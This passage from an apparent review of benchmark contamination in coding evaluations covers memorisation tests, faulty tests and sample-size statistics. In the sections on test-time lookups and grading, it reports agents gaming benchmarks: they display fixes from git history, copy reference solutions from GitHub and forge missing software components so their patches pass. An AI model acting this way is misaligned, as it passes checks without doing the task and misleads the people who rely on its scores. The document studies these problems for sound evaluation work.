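A third test gave the models only the code before each change in the gold patch, without the issue. A task counted as recalled if the model reproduced at least one of the changed passages word for word. The share of tasks recalled ranged from 11.7 per cent for o3-mini to 31.6 per cent for Claude 4 Opus. Liang and colleagues ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so there is no comparison with unleaked tasks to show how often a model would guess a short change correctly.

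The tests also rank the models differently. o3-mini named the right file more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (68 against 60 per cent), but the functions it wrote overlapped much less with the fixed code (3.6 against 15.0 per cent). A model may be able to identify where a bug is without being able to reproduce the code around it. Neither result shows whether the model would have solved the task if the task had not leaked.

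### Probing newer models

In February 2026, OpenAI reported a more aggressive test of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It gave another model, GPT-5, the description, gold patch and tests of each SWE-bench Verified task. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to get details from the model being tested, changing its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new task-specific information each reply contained. Because GPT-5 had the answers, a second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. People also reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

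All three models recalled at least some tasks in detail. One task comes from a Django issue stating that the login code should not query the database when the username is missing. Given the task's number and a fragment of that statement, GPT-5.2 named the right file and method and produced the two lines that the fix adds. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines too early in the method, before the code that looks for a username under another name. With the lines there, programs that pass the username under another name could no longer log anyone in. A model that recalls the text of a fix may therefore still need to understand the code to apply it correctly.

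The example for Claude Opus 4.5 is more ambiguous. The prompt described an Astropy change that stopped an automatic conversion of data, and asked for the code involved. Opus named the file and the method, and gave a comment word for word and the four lines beneath it. The gold patch deletes all of those lines, which were in Astropy before the fix, so Opus could have learned them from an old copy of the project without seeing the fix.

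OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model recalled. It says that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but gives no pass rates to show how much more likely.

The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. This could be because Pro leaked less, but Pro's fixes are also much longer, and a model is less likely to reproduce a long patch in full than a short one it has seen equally often. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, reports that the changes in its refactoring tasks are about 30 times as large as those in SWE-bench Verified and more than twice as large as those in Pro, which implies that Pro's fixes are up to about 15 times as long as Verified's.

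In their human-judged test of SWE-bench Verified, Chen and colleagues found some evidence of a leak for more than 65 per cent of tasks, and recall of the patch or tests for more than 18 per cent. The first rate includes tasks for which a model only named an affected file or symbol. Models in the study by Liang and colleagues named the right file for about half of the newer issues, so much of the 65 per cent could come from knowing the projects. The 18 per cent falls within the 12 to 32 per cent that Liang and colleagues found when models had to continue the code. Chen and colleagues did not put clean tasks through the same procedure, so they could not measure how often the experts mistook a good guess for a memory.

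### Letting a model write past its answer

The tests above give the model part of a task and ask for the rest, which the model can sometimes guess. The continuation test in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, published in November 2026, avoids this by looking for test problems that are not in the prompt. Each base model wrote until it reached a length limit, and a problem counted as leaked only if the model produced the full description and reference solution together. Differences in capitalization and spacing were ignored, but a renamed variable ruled out a match.

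| Base model | HumanEval, description and solution | HumanEval, description | MBPP, description and solution | MBPP, description | HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 76.4% |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 18.9% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 88.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 78.0% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 98.8% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 98.2% | 9.2% | 25.4% | 100.0% |

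The two models that recited most of HumanEval also had the highest scores on it. But Tencent's model recited slightly less than DeepSeek's and scored 12 points higher, so recitation rates are a poor guide to how much leaked tasks inflate scores.

The rates depend heavily on the matching rule. On HumanEval+, which has the same problems as HumanEval but some different reference solutions, ERNIE recited 98.8 per cent of the descriptions, yet only 6.1 per cent of the problems counted as leaked under the strict rule. The length limit probably also matters. ERNIE recited 25 per cent of the descriptions in MBPP, where the limit was 256 tokens, and 45 per cent in MBPP+, a version with more tests and fewer problems, where the limit was 1,024. A low rate can therefore mean that the model reached the limit before it could recite more, and the researchers note that even a rate of zero does not prove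 that the training data is free of leaked tasks.

Strict matching can also produce false positives. All four models appeared to recite 13 to 14 per cent of WinoGrande, a language test built from pairs of sentences that differ in a single word. A model given one sentence can write the other without having seen it before. The researchers recognized the problem because the rate was about the same for every model, including the two that recited almost nothing else.

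Continuation works on base models, but the models people use as coding agents have had further training. For those, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats a test by Schaeffer and Räuker on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The researchers used a judge model to check the models' output for rules that the hidden tests enforce but the task never states. When the models worked on tasks normally, such rules appeared in Kimi K3.1 Pro's output for 9 of 63 tasks and in the earlier Kimi K3's output for one. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 and 6 of 66.

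The older model's 6 cases out of 66 give a rough upper limit on how often a capable model guesses a rule or the judge makes a mistake, assuming that both models guess about equally well. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 34 cases are far above that limit.

The recalled rules also seem to affect the answers. In a task about radioactivity in food, Kimi K3.1 Pro considered adding a correction to its calculation but rejected it because of an instruction that the task does not contain. Its answer passed the hidden test. Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file so that it contradicted a remembered rule, and the model kept following the old rule. Their experiment shows that recall changes what the model does, which can't be shown just by having the model recite the rule.

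### Screening in practice

Benchmark creators and model developers use simpler checks before they publish scores. Raghavendra and colleagues compared the gold patches with model solutions that passed their tests. Their refactoring tasks have newly written descriptions, but the gold patches come from real changes to public projects. They measured Jaccard similarity, the number of added lines two patches share divided by the number of distinct added lines across both. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. For tasks that ask the model to write tests, it was around 0.1.

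They conclude that the models wrote their solutions independently, since recited patches would have a similarity close to 1. They describe the solutions as sharing a third to half of their added lines with the gold patch, but this understates the overlap. If two patches have equally many added lines and a Jaccard similarity of J, the share of lines they have in common is:

shared lines = 2J / (1 + J)

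For J = 0.51 this is 68 per cent, and for J = 0.35 it is 52 per cent. High overlap doesn't necessarily mean that a model has memorised the solution, because refactoring often moves existing code to a new place, and two programmers who move the same code will add the same lines. An average can also hide a few near-perfect copies. Raghavendra and colleagues accept that the check does not rule out leaks. A baseline would make the check more informative, such as the similarity between gold patches and model solutions for refactoring tasks newer than the models.

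Anthropic screens for memorization when it reports SWE-bench results. In a footnote to its 2026 release page for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic says the screens flagged some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. It reports that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 holds without those tasks, but doesn't give the number of flagged tasks or the scores without them. Raghavendra and colleagues understood the published scores to exclude the flagged tasks, but the footnote does not state this.

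According to an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, a Claude model estimated the probability that each submitted patch came from memory. It looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If it flagged a task for any model, Anthropic removed that task from every model's score. At a probability threshold of 0.7, this removed 8 to 15 per cent of the tasks.

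| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points |

Removing the flagged tasks narrowed Mythos Preview's lead by at most 3.5 points, leaving it at least 6 points ahead on each benchmark. The leaks the screen could detect therefore do not change the ranking. The scores may still be inflated, because a leak that helps both models equally does not change the difference between them.

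The 3.5 points don't measure inflation either. If they came from a benchmark that lost 15 per cent of its tasks, Mythos Preview's lead must have been about 23 points larger on the flagged tasks than on the others (3.5 / 0.15). Memorisation could explain that gap, but so could the way the screen selects tasks. A patch that closely resembles the gold patch usually passes the tests, so most flagged tasks were solved by at least one model. A stronger model solves more tasks and so triggers more flags. Removing those tasks therefore takes away more of its successes than of its rival's, even if neither model has memorised anything.

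### Similar answers without memory

All these screens have trouble with short fixes, because different programmers often write them the same way. One of OpenAI's examples is a Django task whose fix changes the end of a pattern for valid usernames. If Gemini 3 Flash recited the task description correctly, the description includes the corrected pattern, so a model can copy the fix without recalling it.

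Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, proposes solving the same task several times in separate sessions. The idea is that a model working out a solution will vary its code between sessions, whereas a remembered solution will come out the same every time. Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text of nine SWE-bench Verified issues, five times each and without the code, and calculated a score for each task:

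contamination score = 0.5 × g + 0.3 × (1 − d) + 0.2 × (1 − s)

Here g is the average similarity of the five answers to the gold patch, s is the standard deviation of that similarity, and d is the diversity of the answers. A score of 0.6 or more counts as contamination.

Three tasks passed that threshold. For each of the two Django tasks in OpenAI's examples, about usernames and logins, Opus gave the same answer all five times. These answers were close to the gold patch and scored 0.96 and 1.00. Opus produced them within six seconds, without any analysis. For the other six tasks, it first discussed the problem and then wrote varied patches, which scored from 0.37 to 0.53.

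The third contaminated task, from Astropy, shows a weakness in the formula. If a model always gives the same answer, d and s are zero and the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × g, so a similarity of only 0.2 reaches the threshold. The Astropy answers had a similarity of 0.28, lower than for four of the six tasks that Song classifies as genuine reasoning. Song suggests that the model had memorized a different solution, perhaps from an online discussion. But the model may have repeated its answer only because Song used the setting that makes answers as repeatable as possible.

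Short answers also have less room to vary. The two Django answers took at most 256 tokens, while those for the six other tasks averaged more than 1,000. Song reports that the score separates contaminated from genuine tasks perfectly (p ≈ 0.012), but the final groups follow the score's own threshold. With the labels Song assigned before the experiment, two tasks outside the suspected group score higher than one inside it, and the same test gives p ≈ 0.048. A proper check would test Opus on many short fixes that are newer than the model. If it also gave five identical answers to each, repetition would not be evidence of memory.

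The low-scoring suspected task is the Astropy change whose deleted lines Opus 4.5 had recited for OpenAI. Opus 4.6 wrote five different patches for it, and none passed the tests in a separate run with the code available. Song concludes that contamination depends on the model as well as the task. The result also fits the simpler explanation that the Claude models remember Astropy's old code but not the fix.

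### Memory that leaves no trace

Models can also benefit from tasks they cannot recite. Roberts and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better on Codeforces problems that appeared more often on GitHub, although it was no better at recalling their titles. Semantic duplicates are even harder to detect with recall tests, because a model that learned a solution from a reworded problem has no original text to reproduce.

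Further training can hide a leak as well. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks to the fine-tuning data of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on clean questions. The table shows average scores across the six benchmarks.

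| Model and stage | With the leak | Without the leak | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, after fine-tuning | 47.2% | 38.4% | 8.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after reinforcement learning | 45.6% | 40.5% | 5.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after fine-tuning | 40.7% | 33.3% | 7.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after reinforcement learning | 41.7% | 35.4% | 6.3 points |

Before reinforcement learning, the best detection method could tell the questions Qwen had seen from those it hadn't with an AUC of 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. Detection became harder as reinforcement learning continued, but more than half of the score advantage remained. Wang and colleagues trace the harder detection to a part of the training method that limits how much each update can change the model. When they removed that part, seen and unseen questions stayed distinguishable.

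They also added the leaked questions at the very end of training, to models that already reasoned well. Scores rose sharply, but nearly all the detection methods did little better than guessing. These methods compare a model's confidence on leaked and unseen questions, and the models had become more confident on similar unseen questions too. Likewise, if a leak also raises scores on clean tasks, the gap between leaked and clean scores misses part of the inflation.

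These experiments did not include coding tasks, and many of the methods tested rely on the probabilities a model assigns to words. Whether reinforcement learning also stops a model from reproducing a gold patch remains untested. The hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro's output show that specific test content can remain recoverable from a finished model.

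## Faulty tests, test-time lookups and small samples as other causes of a gap

A model can score higher on leaked tasks than on clean ones for reasons other than memory. Faulty tests may reject more correct programs in the clean set, an agent may look up the answers to the leaked tasks while it works, or the sets may be too small to rule out chance. The same problems can also hide the effect of a real leak.

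### How common faulty tests are

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). The tests for 49 tasks require details of a particular implementation, such as a function name that the issue does not mention. The tests for another 26 check features that the issue does not ask for. One SymPy task, for example, describes a single bug, but its tests cover all three bugs that the original fix dealt with.

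*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the 59.4 per cent applies only to these hard tasks. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, examined all 500. They gave each task's description and tests to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and flagged the task if both models judged that the tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. In a trial on tasks with known answers, this method caught 89 per cent of the faulty tasks and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the sound ones, but the trial included only clear cases.

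SWE-Bench Pro has similar problems. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation to use it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the tasks and removed another 89.

| Benchmark | Audit | Tasks examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 hard tasks | 82 with serious faults |
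| SWE-bench Verified | Aggarwal and Hu | 500 | 117 with tests that are too strict |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI, July 2026 | 731 | 200 broken according to an AI-assisted review, 249 according to engineers |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Aggarwal and Hu | 731 | 258 with tests that are too strict |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Dan and colleagues | 731 | 480 repaired or removed, 141 of them mainly for unstated requirements |

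For 228 of the repaired tasks, the main change was to the grading setup or to a note about the environment, so the last row does not mean that two thirds of the grades were wrong. Often the engineers only restricted the grader to the relevant tests, which prevents crashes and timeouts but may not change a particular result.

Other tests are too lenient. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench and found 26 Verified tasks whose original tests were too weak. Of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for these tasks, 92 were wrong, and 76 of the 92 were for Django or SymPy. *SWE-Proof* (2026) rejected a larger share, 26.8 per cent of the patches that passed every Verified test. However, it compared patches with the gold patch on inputs that no test covers, where a patch can differ without being wrong if the issue doesn't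 specify the behaviour.

### How faults change a gap

Let s be the share of tasks that a model really solves, d the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and w the share of wrong solutions that they accept. Then:

pass rate = s × (1 − d) + (1 − s) × w

If d and w are the same in the leaked and clean sets, subtracting one pass rate from the other gives:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − d − w)

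With d = 0.2 and w = 0.1, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to a measured gap of 14, so equal faults in both sets make the effect of a leak look smaller than it is.

If the tests are faultier in one set than in the other, a gap can appear even when the model has memorised nothing. Suppose a model correctly solves 80 per cent of the tasks in each set, but the tests reject 10 per cent of its correct solutions in the leaked set and 30 per cent in the clean set. It then scores 72 per cent on the leaked set and 56 per cent on the clean set, a gap of 16 points. If the leaked set has the worse tests, the same difference can hide a 16-point inflation caused by leakage.

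It is hard to guess which way faulty tests shift the gap. The newer, automatically collected sets may well have more faults than the hand-screened Verified tasks, but new tasks can also have few. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 186 tasks that ask for whole programs, a judge model attributed at least one failure to the task itself in only 29 of 744 attempts. The judge examined only failures, so it could not find tests that were too lenient.

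Removing faulty tasks from only one set makes the gap a worse measure of leakage. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), removing Verified tasks with major faults raised the score of an agent using Claude 4.5 Opus from 79.2 to 84.1 per cent, and also removing those with minor faults raised it to 90.8. Cleaning only the leaked set would therefore add 5 to 12 points to the gap. The bias is greatest if auditors look for faults only among tasks that models fail, because they then remove failures but keep undeserved passes.

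### Details that only memory can supply

Faulty tests can affect leaked and clean tasks differently, because a model may remember what a faulty test requires. On the Django task whose tests require the unstated parameter `edit_only`, a working patch with a different name fails, so GPT-5.2's memory of the name gave it an advantage over an equally able model that had never seen it. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed hidden rules that gave it the same kind of advantage.

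Aggarwal and Hu call tests of this kind *overspecified*. On such a task, let s be the chance that the model writes a working fix, g the chance that it guesses the missing detail or infers it from the project, and m the chance that it remembers the detail. If these are independent:

pass rate = s × [m + (1 − m) × g]

With s = 0.8, g = 0.3 and m = 0.5, the pass rate is 52 per cent. Without the leak, m would be zero and the pass rate would be 24 per cent. The leak adds 28 points on these tasks, although the model writes working fixes equally often in both cases. This is inflation by definition, but the score without the leak would understate the model's ability, since the tests would reject most of its working fixes.

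The available data put a limit on how much inflation can arise this way. On average, the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31 per cent of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged and 88 per cent of the others. Flagged tasks make up 23 per cent of the benchmark, so they contribute about 7 points (0.23 × 31) to an average score of about 75. Even if all those passes came from memory, remembered details would inflate the average by about 7 points, not counting any overspecified tasks that the judges missed. OpenAI's evidence suggests a similar limit for GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, and the model may have guessed some of the solutions.

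That is probably too little to explain the standardised gaps on Verified of 15 points for GPT-4o and 18.5 points for DeepSeek-V3, but it could explain all of Doubao-Seed's 2.5-point gap.

A model with a better memory could gain more. Aggarwal and Hu had Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, and 61 per cent passed. If all the patches that passed were correct, the 30 submissions had each lost 33 to 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 points, that an equally able model could have won by remembering the missing details. This is an upper limit, because looser tests also let wrong patches through. When Opus 5.5 loosened tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 per cent of the failed patches passed.

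Giving models the missing names is a more direct way to measure how much those names affect scores. In *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), three models attempted 68 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, first without hints and then with the names, locations and inputs of the new functions that the tests rely on.

| Model | Without hints | With names, locations and inputs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.3% | 29.4% | 19.1 points |
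| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.9% | 14.7% | 11.8 points |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 55.9% | 73.5% | 17.6 points |

A model that remembered the original code would have the same information, so these gains roughly indicate how much remembering the code would raise a score. The estimates are imprecise because each model attempted each version only once. When GPT 5.6 Luna also received descriptions of what the functions do, its score fell to 57.4 per cent, although more information should not have hurt it. The published version of Pro already states many of the names, so remembering them would help less there. The effect can be much larger in other fields. According to *ALIAS* (2026), a paper on formal specifications of software, stating the expected names raised models' correctness on one benchmark up to 11-fold.

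The remedy is to state the missing requirements. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, engineers added them to the instructions without describing the original solution. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its fix, then had to solve the repaired task from the text alone. One repaired task is to list the applications installed on a Mac. The tests expect the name "Sample", but the old instructions led models to return "Sample.app". No model had solved the task before the repair, and all five systems tested afterwards did. The models were evidently able to do the task, but either did not recall the expected name or did not use it.

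If researchers repair both sets in this way and run the models again, the change in the gap shows how much of it came from remembered details.

### Answers available during the test

A model can also look up a solution while it is working on the task, even if it was trained before the task existed.

Sometimes the task description contains the answer. Programmers who report a bug often suggest a fix. *SWE-Bench+*, a 2024 study by Reem Aleithan and colleagues cited in *Between Spoilers and Guesswork*, found solutions in the issue reports and comments of SWE-bench tasks. Dan and colleagues attribute 22 of their repairs and removals on Pro mainly to instructions that gave away part of the solution or the tests. One instruction for the email program Tutanota named the block of code to change and the function it surrounds.

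Such hints create a gap if they are more common in one set than in the other. Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of tasks that contain the solution and 60 per cent of the rest. If 30 per cent of leaked tasks and 10 per cent of clean ones contain the solution, the model scores 69 per cent on the leaked set and 63 per cent on the clean set, a 6-point gap that has nothing to do with memory. Researchers can avoid this by removing tasks with hints from both sets, or by comparing leaked and clean tasks separately among those with hints and those without.

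The project's version history is another source. Git, the program that records changes to a project, can hold later versions that include the fix, and an agent can display them with a single command. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compares scores on SWE-Bench Pro before and after the removal of this information:

| Model | Original environment | Sanitised environment | Drop | Tasks solved after displaying the fix |
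|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 points | 4.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 points | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 points | 4.3% |

GPT 5.4 displayed the fix in more tasks than its drop in score accounts for, so it could probably have solved some of those tasks anyway. Opus 4.6's score fell by more than its direct lookups explain. It may have also found hints in neighbouring changes, or the extra drop may be due to chance. The scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed or rose slightly.

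Web access can have a larger effect. Dan and colleagues describe a frontier model that copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 solved tasks. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The loss of 114 tasks is 15.6 per cent of the benchmark, but this overstates the effect somewhat, because rerunning only solved tasks can reveal losses but no gains, and the model would have failed a few on a second attempt anyway. They also cite a separate repair of Pro that counted changes in both directions. Blocking lookups turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 failures into passes, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

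A model that looks up solutions during a test can appear to have memorised them. If the leaked set is public and the clean set is unpublished, only the leaked tasks have solutions online. A model with web access will then score higher on them even if none were in its training data. Running the leaked set once with web access and once without shows how much lookups contribute. Any gap between the leaked and clean sets that remains without access can still come from memorisation.

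### Running both sets under the same conditions

Both sets should run in the same sealed environment, with no later project history and no internet access except the connection to the model. The agent software, time and step limits, and number of attempts should also be the same.

Each of these settings can produce a gap by itself. Dan and colleagues ran three models with three agent programs on the 642 tasks of Pro V2. The choice of program changed the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 by less than 2 points, but Inkling scored between 84.1 and 91.6 per cent depending on the program. Testing Inkling with its worst program on one set of tasks and its best on another could therefore add 7.5 points to a gap. The number of attempts matters even more. A model with a 50 per cent chance of solving each task in one attempt scores 87.5 per cent if a task counts as solved when any of three independent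 attempts succeeds.

Grading needs the same care. Agents that could not download a missing software component sometimes forged one, and their solutions passed when the grader used the same environment. For V2, the grader applies each patch to a fresh copy of the project, where forgeries outside the patch have no effect. The program that reads the test results can also introduce errors. Yu and colleagues found that in one Django task, SWE-bench's program had recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Correcting such errors exposed 79 wrong patches that had counted as passes on Verified.

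### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose a model's true pass rates are 70 per cent on leaked tasks and 60 per cent on clean ones, and each set has n independent tasks. The standard error of the measured gap is:

SE = √[(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / n] = √(0.45 / n)

At the 5 per cent level, a gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Measured gaps scatter around the true one, so a true gap of exactly that size would pass the threshold only half the time. To pass it 80 per cent of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

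0.10 = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.45 / n)

n = 2.8² × 0.45 / 0.10² ≈ 353

Each set therefore needs about 353 tasks. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. Distinguishing 70 from 50 per cent takes only about 90 tasks per set, but distinguishing 70 from 65 per cent takes about 1,370.

A large leaked set cannot make up for a small clean one. With 57 clean tasks, as in SWE-rebench's February 2026 run, and a pass rate of 60 per cent, the clean score alone has a standard error of 6.5 points. Even with unlimited leaked tasks, the true gap would have to be about 18 points for the measured gap to have an 80 per cent chance of being statistically significant.

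### Why the real sample is often smaller

The calculation assumes independent tasks, but tasks from one project resemble each other. A model that knows Django well will do better on many Django tasks at once. If n tasks come equally from k projects, and the results of two tasks from one project have a correlation of ρ, the set is worth only this many independent tasks:

effective number = n / [1 + (n/k − 1) × ρ]

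With 12 projects and a modest correlation of 0.05 between tasks from the same project, 353 tasks give about as much information as 146 independent ones. Adding tasks from the same projects helps less and less, because the effective number can never exceed k/ρ, the number of projects divided by the correlation, which is 240 here. Raising that limit takes more projects. Much of this problem disappears if the leaked and clean tasks come from the same projects in the same proportions, since a difficult project then lowers both scores. Even then, the result may not apply to other kinds of tasks or projects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the benchmark as limited to simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects.

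Resampling whole projects, as Adkins and Trapaidze did, gives a confidence interval that takes this into account. Aggarwal and Hu similarly resampled whole tasks instead of individual patches. In their control experiment, 120 of 417 failed patches passed the loosened tests, but 96 of them came from only five tasks. Treating the patches as independent would give a 95 per cent interval of about 24 to 33 per cent for the share that passed, while resampling whole tasks gives 13 to 45 per cent.

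Repeated runs reduce only part of the uncertainty in a pass rate. With r runs of each of n tasks, the standard error is √[(B + W/r) / n], where B is the variance in the model's chance of success from task to task and W is the average variance between runs on the same task. More runs shrink W/r, but only more tasks reduce the contribution of B. In the tests with three agent programs, differences between tasks explained 32 per cent of the variance in outcomes, and 65 per cent remained unexplained. Dan and colleagues attribute this remainder to variation between runs. However, each combination of model and program normally had one counted attempt per task, so the remainder also includes lasting differences in which tasks suit which model, and repeating the runs would not remove these.

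Adding more models has a similar limit because they all attempt the same tasks, as the ten leading submissions in Wu and colleagues' study did. Suppose the results of any two submissions have a correlation of 0.6. The average of ten then has a variance of (1 + 9 × 0.6) / 10, or 0.64 times that of one submission, so the ten give about as much precision as 1.6 independent ones. Leading submissions are indeed hard to tell apart, and *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports no statistically reliable difference in any of the 29 pairs it compared at the top of the Verified leaderboard.

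### When a model solves almost everything

A gap also shrinks as scores approach 100 per cent. The table shows a leak that always doubles the odds of solving a task, with the sample size calculated as before:

| Pass rate on clean tasks | Pass rate on leaked tasks | Gap | Tasks needed in each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points | about 130 |
| 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 points | about 260 |
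| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 points | about 960 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 points | about 4,700 |

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2. If it solved 99 per cent of a matched clean set, the gap of 0.4 percentage points could mean that it has memorised no solutions, or that it has memorised many but could solve the tasks without them. The fixes for the V2 tasks are older than the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions do not prevent memorisation in training.

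The gap can be larger on harder tasks, but choosing tasks because models failed them introduces another bias. V2 has a Hard subset of 51 tasks, on which scores range from 52.9 to 98.0 per cent. A task qualified only if at least two of five model families failed it at least once. That rule excludes any task that all the models solve from memory, so the subset would understate a leak that affects all of them. Selecting tasks by the size of the fix, or by the results of a model that has not seen them, would avoid this problem.

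### Decisions to make before scoring

Researchers have many reasonable ways to label tasks, exclude faulty ones and match the two sets. If no true gap exists and they try ten independent versions of the comparison, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Real versions overlap, so the chance is usually lower, but still well above 5 per cent. These choices can matter a lot, as the similarity threshold did in Riddell and colleagues' study.

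Before running any model, researchers should therefore decide which tasks count as leaked or clean, how to exclude faulty ones, which features the two sets must match on, how many runs to do and which statistical test to use. They also need a rule for attempts that crash or time out. In their comparison of agent programs, Dan and colleagues repeated such attempts once, but only if they had not passed. This can only raise scores, so doing it for just one set would bias the gap.

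Aggarwal and Hu developed their instructions for the judge models on 138 tasks, set accuracy targets, and then scored the other 206 tasks once, without changing the instructions. Yang, Qin and colleagues took similar precautions when they checked whether web searches turned up the solutions to SWE-bench tasks. They chose 20 tasks by a fixed pseudo-random order, prepared two search queries for each, and treated every hit as provisional until a person confirmed it.

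Publishing the labels lets others repeat the analysis with different choices. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every score should come with a record of audits, hidden requirements and leakage checks, and with a second score on any cleaner subset. He notes that OpenAI published the results of its two audits but not its verdicts on individual tasks. Without those verdicts, nobody else can recalculate a model's gap using only the tasks OpenAI found sound.
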